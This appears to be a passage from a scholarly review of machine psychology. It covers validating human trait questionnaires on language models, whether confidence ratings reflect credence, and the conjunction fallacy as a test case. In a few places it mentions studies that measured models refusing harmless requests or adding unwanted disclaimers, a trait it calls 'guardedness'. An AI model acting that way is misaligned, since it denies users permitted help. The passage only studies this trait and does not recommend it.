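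It is less obvious which confidence rating looks good, since some users want certainty and others want modesty. Suspicion can also be a good reason to change a credence. The students in the study by Gigerenzer and colleagues knew that quizzes contain trick questions, and a model whose confidence falls when a question looks like a test item may be allowing for them too. To find out, researchers could put the same question in an exam and in an ordinary request. The lifespan task is also useful here, because life tables fix the probability that a guess is right. An exam heading gives a model no reason to change its rating on this task, so any change would be a distortion.

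### Moving trait questionnaires from people to models

The most direct way to find out whether a human test works on models is to repeat, with models, the studies that validated it on people. Jung and colleagues did this for the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, using 17 models with five runs each.

The models' answers were moderately reliable. When the researchers reworded the items, most models were as consistent as the 150 Americans who answered both versions. Changing "Your answer:" to "Your answer?" left at least 75% of answers unchanged for most models. Only reversing the answer scale made the answers much less consistent.

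The researchers then tested validity in two ways. First, they checked whether the models' scores were related to each other as people's are. In people, scores for sexism and racism tend to rise together, as do support for authority and "benevolent" sexism, the view that women are pure and need protection, while concern for fairness goes with less hostile sexism. The models showed all three patterns, with correlations of 0.47, 0.43 and −0.37. Second, the researchers compared the scores with how the models behaved in ordinary tasks, which were writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to white and Black users who were otherwise identical, and giving advice on moral dilemmas. In people, such scores are somewhat related to behaviour, but across the models the correlations between scores and behaviour were weakly positive or negative. Larger models within a family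 often gave more racially skewed housing recommendations while scoring lower for racism on the questionnaire.

These correlations are imprecise. With 17 models, a correlation of 0.47 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.77, and several of the models came from the same families. Each attitude also had only one behavioural task, and the measure of sexism in the letters was a count of stereotypical words. Still, the results make it hard to argue that the questionnaires can substitute for watching what models do.

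Agreement between questionnaires is also weaker evidence in models than in people. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen gave 14 models the answers of 272 real people on one psychological scale and had the models predict the same people's answers on six others. The predicted answers showed the same pattern of correlations between scales as the human answers, but the correlations were stronger. So models have learned which attitudes tend to go together. A model that uses this knowledge to fill in two questionnaires can produce the expected correlation between them whatever its own tendencies are.

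Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, ran a much larger test with Big Five questionnaires. They first assessed whether the items in five questionnaires made sense for a language model. The original items, written for humans, did not make enough sense, but items adapted for models could. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families.

Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, so the questionnaire barely distinguishes one model from another. Four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or more and were practically one score. Comparisons between base models, which have only learned to predict text, and versions trained to follow instructions suggested that the further training had moved scores towards socially desirable traits. If most models have learned to present themselves as friendly, careful, curious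 and calm, their scores will differ little between models or between traits.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They tested 56 models, using behavioural tasks as well as questionnaires, and measured risk preferences as well as personality.

Contreras tested whether the trouble with these questionnaires is that they ask about human traits. He wrote 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The 25 models' answers formed five stable factors with excellent internal reliability (at least 0.93). People then rated samples of what the models wrote for users. The average correlation between a model's self-description and the human ratings was 0.09.

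Guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse, is the most informative case because human raters judged it more reliably than any other factor. Their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Only verbosity showed some agreement, with a correlation of 0.40, which could be chance with only 25 models.

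The study also shows a risk of using language models as judges. The self-descriptions of responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to the user, correlated at 0.53 with ratings from other language models but at 0.18 with ratings from people. A researcher who relied on the model judges would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate.

### How much of this applies to confidence

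A personality questionnaire is meant to distinguish between respondents, so it needs a varied population, whereas a confidence rating mainly has to distinguish between questions. If a model is 90% sure of its answer about the Nile and 60% sure of its answer about the Amazon, the difference can be informative even if every other model would give the same two ratings. The finding that models' personality scores hardly differ is therefore no reason to expect confidence ratings to fail. Researchers can learn how one model's confidence varies by asking it many different questions, even though repeated runs of that model don't count as separate participants.

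Answering personality items also requires a model to generalise about its own behaviour, and training may never have given it any reason to do this accurately. A confidence rating concerns an answer that is usually in the context, and Kumaran and colleagues showed that activations computed from such an answer can affect the rating. In Smolin and Wilder's study, the strongest models' stated probabilities also predicted their decisions well, far better than the trait questionnaires predicted behaviour.

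Researchers can also compare confidence with the truth, whereas nobody has an answer key for extraversion. But an answer key doesn't show whether two respondents use the rating scale in the same way. Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, describe a standard equation for how an answer depends on the property it should measure. Applied to confidence, it says:

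rating = α + λ × credence + error

Here α is a respondent's general tendency to give high or low ratings, and λ is how strongly the rating responds to the credence. Measurement invariance requires α and λ to be the same for both respondents. Suppose one respondent has α = 0 and λ = 1, and another has α = 50 and λ = 0.5. If both have a credence of 70%, the first gives a rating of 70% and the second gives 85%, so the second appears more confident.

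If a model's stated confidence is 85% but its answers are right 70% of the time, it may be overconfident, or it may have a well-calibrated credence of 70% and overstate it when reporting. Bets with known payoffs can distinguish the two cases. As with the trait questionnaires, researchers should check reports against behaviour, not just against other reports.

### The dispute over machine psychology

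*Machine Psychology* (2023), by Thilo Hagendorff and, in its later version, several colleagues, argues for testing language models with experiments that psychologists developed for people. The aim is to find regularities in behaviour by varying a model's inputs and observing its outputs, without relying on its self-reports. On this view, a self-report describes a model under a particular prompt and shouldn't be treated as a fact about the model in general.

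In an influential early study, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 twelve classic reasoning problems. It answered six correctly, and all twelve of its answers were ones that people might give. But small changes to the problems could produce very different answers, and Binz and Schulz acknowledged that the famous versions might have been in the model's training data. They also had the model make a series of choices in longer experiments, which are harder to pass from memory.

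In *Is Machine Psychology Here?*, Löhn and colleagues (2024) proposed seven requirements for such studies to meet the standards of psychological testing and checked 25 studies against them. The studies lacked suitable methods for establishing reliability and construct validity. It was unclear how much irrelevant influences, such as test items in the training data, had affected the results, and many of the studies could not be reproduced. Löhn and colleagues concluded that researchers should redefine psychological constructs for language models instead of borrowing them from human psychology.

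Sühr and colleagues go further and call for an end to the practice. They compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. In their view, a personality test is calibrated to a human population at every step. Psychologists choose its items because people's answers vary together in a certain way, and they trust its scores because they predict what people do. We can't assume that a language model's answers vary together in the same way or that its scores predict what it does.

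The best defence of machine psychology is that many experiments don't need a calibrated scale. Jhang lowered the base rate of a disease from 30% to 1% to test whether a model's estimate would fall by the right amount. This compares two answers from the same model, so "8%" needn't mean the same thing from a model as from a nurse. Sühr and colleagues accept part of this argument, counting the ability to change a question and observe the effect on the same model as one of the field's great advantages. *Machine Psychology* also defends psychological vocabulary as a "thick description" of behaviour. Next-token prediction underlies everything a model writes, so citing it explains very little about why the model makes one mistake and not another.

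Critics can object that "the model neglects base rates" claims more than the observation that its estimate fell too little when the base rate changed. The phrase suggests that the model has the habit people have, for the same reason, and that what works on people will work on it. *AI Psychometrics*, which favours using human questionnaires on models, tries to avoid this implication by describing models' traits as metaphorical, as traces of the many people who wrote their training text. But a metaphorical trait still has to predict something, and in the studies by Jung, Zierahn and Contreras the scores predicted or distinguished very little.

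Contreras built a questionnaire specifically for language models, and it failed as well. Supporters of human tests could cite this as evidence that the critics' remedy has worked poorly so far. Sühr and colleagues can reasonably reply that they want researchers to validate tests before trusting them, and that Contreras found the failure by validating the questionnaire. Still, the result suggests that the problem lies partly in asking models to describe themselves, and that new constructs alone won't fix it.

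Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear what a study claims. A study can report that a model's confidence ratings exceed its accuracy by nine points without assuming anything about what underlies the ratings. Claiming that the model feels as sure as people do requires measurement invariance between models and people, and claiming that it is overconfident for the same reasons requires evidence about causes.

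### Four explanations of a human-like bias

When a model and a group of people make the same systematic error, there are at least four possible reasons.

The first possible explanation for a human-like error is that almost any noisy or inattentive respondent would make it. The hard-easy effect is one example. Sühr and colleagues give another from a Big Five questionnaire, where human averages range from 2.89 to 3.66 out of 5, depending on the trait. Half the items are reverse-scored, so a respondent who strongly agrees with both "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet" gets (5 + 1) / 2 = 3. Any respondent who gives the same answer to every item will therefore look about as extraverted as the average person. According to Sühr and colleagues, something like this happens even with some of the larger models, as several of the same researchers had found in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests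 for Large Language Models*. Researchers can test for this by simulating a respondent that has no flaw except noise or a fixed habit. If the simulation produces an error of the same size, the noise or habit is enough to explain it.

A model may also reproduce the error because it has learned to predict what people write. In that case, the error should already appear in the base model and depend on the supposed writer. If the error grows when the prompt attributes the text to a hurried student and disappears when the prompt attributes the text to a statistician, imitation is a good explanation.

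Post-training can create a similar error on its own, for instance if raters reward answers that sound certain. A comparison between a base model and the chatbot made from it would then show the error only in the chatbot. But base models and chatbots need different prompts, so a difference between the two may come from the prompts. Researchers would have stronger evidence if they trained several copies of the base model with different rewards and the error changed with the reward.

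Finally, the model may reach its answer by a process like the human one, such as judging from a small sample of remembered cases. A network and a brain are physically very different, but the steps and what they respond to would be similar. The best evidence would come from a new manipulation whose effect on people nobody had yet published. If it changed the error by a similar amount in people and in the model, the model couldn't have copied the result. Researchers could also disrupt the supposed step inside the network and see whether the error went away.

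These explanations can be true together. Learning to imitate human judgments could lead a model to compute them roughly as people do, because that may be the most efficient way to predict them.

### Linda the bank teller

The conjunction fallacy is a good case to try the scheme on. In the best-known version, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about social justice. Respondents are asked whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more probable. But 85% of one group of students chose it in research that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. GPT-3 also chose it when Binz and Schulz gave it the problem.

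Noise can produce some of these errors. Suppose a respondent's underlying probabilities are 5% for bank teller and 4% for feminist bank teller, and each estimate has a random error of about 3 points. The difference between the two estimates has a typical error of 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, and the respondent puts them in the wrong order 41% of the time. If the first probability were 30%, this would almost never happen. Symmetrical noise can't push the error rate above 50% while the underlying order is right, however close the two probabilities are, so noise alone doesn't explain the 85% error rate.

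GPT-3's single answer to a famous question can't decide between the remaining explanations. For that, researchers would need a few hundred new characters with new occupations and hobbies. Each explanation predicts something different about them:

| Explanation | Expected errors on new problems |
|---|---|
| Noise | In fewer than half, mostly where the two probabilities are close |
| Memory of the Linda problem | Few or none |
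| Imitation of human judgments in general | In the base model too, and dependent on the supposed writer |
| Style learned in post-training | Few in the base model, more in the chatbot |
| Shared process of judging by resemblance | More when the added detail fits the description better, even if the two probabilities are equally far apart |

Binz and Schulz found that small changes to a problem could alter GPT-3's answers. This suggests that the model relied on memorized text, although a fragile process shared with humans could produce the same pattern. *Machine Psychology* reports that some human-like biases have faded in newer models. For a problem as famous as the Linda problem, this is equally ambiguous, because a newer model may reason better or may just have been trained on more explanations of why "bank teller" is the right choice.

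Asking about the two events in separate conversations would make the right answer harder to recall, because neither conversation would include both events. Suppose a model were tested this way on 200 new characters and gave the more detailed event the higher probability for 120 of them. Noise alone would produce a result at least that high less than 1% of the time. Researchers could then vary how well the added details fit the characters and repeat the experiment on the base model.

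Researchers could also offer the model bets. If it paid more for a bet on the detailed description than it paid, in a separate conversation, for a bet on the simple one, its choices would reflect the same mistaken probability as its answers. That would be some evidence of a mistaken belief, and it would be hard to explain as a habit of wording.
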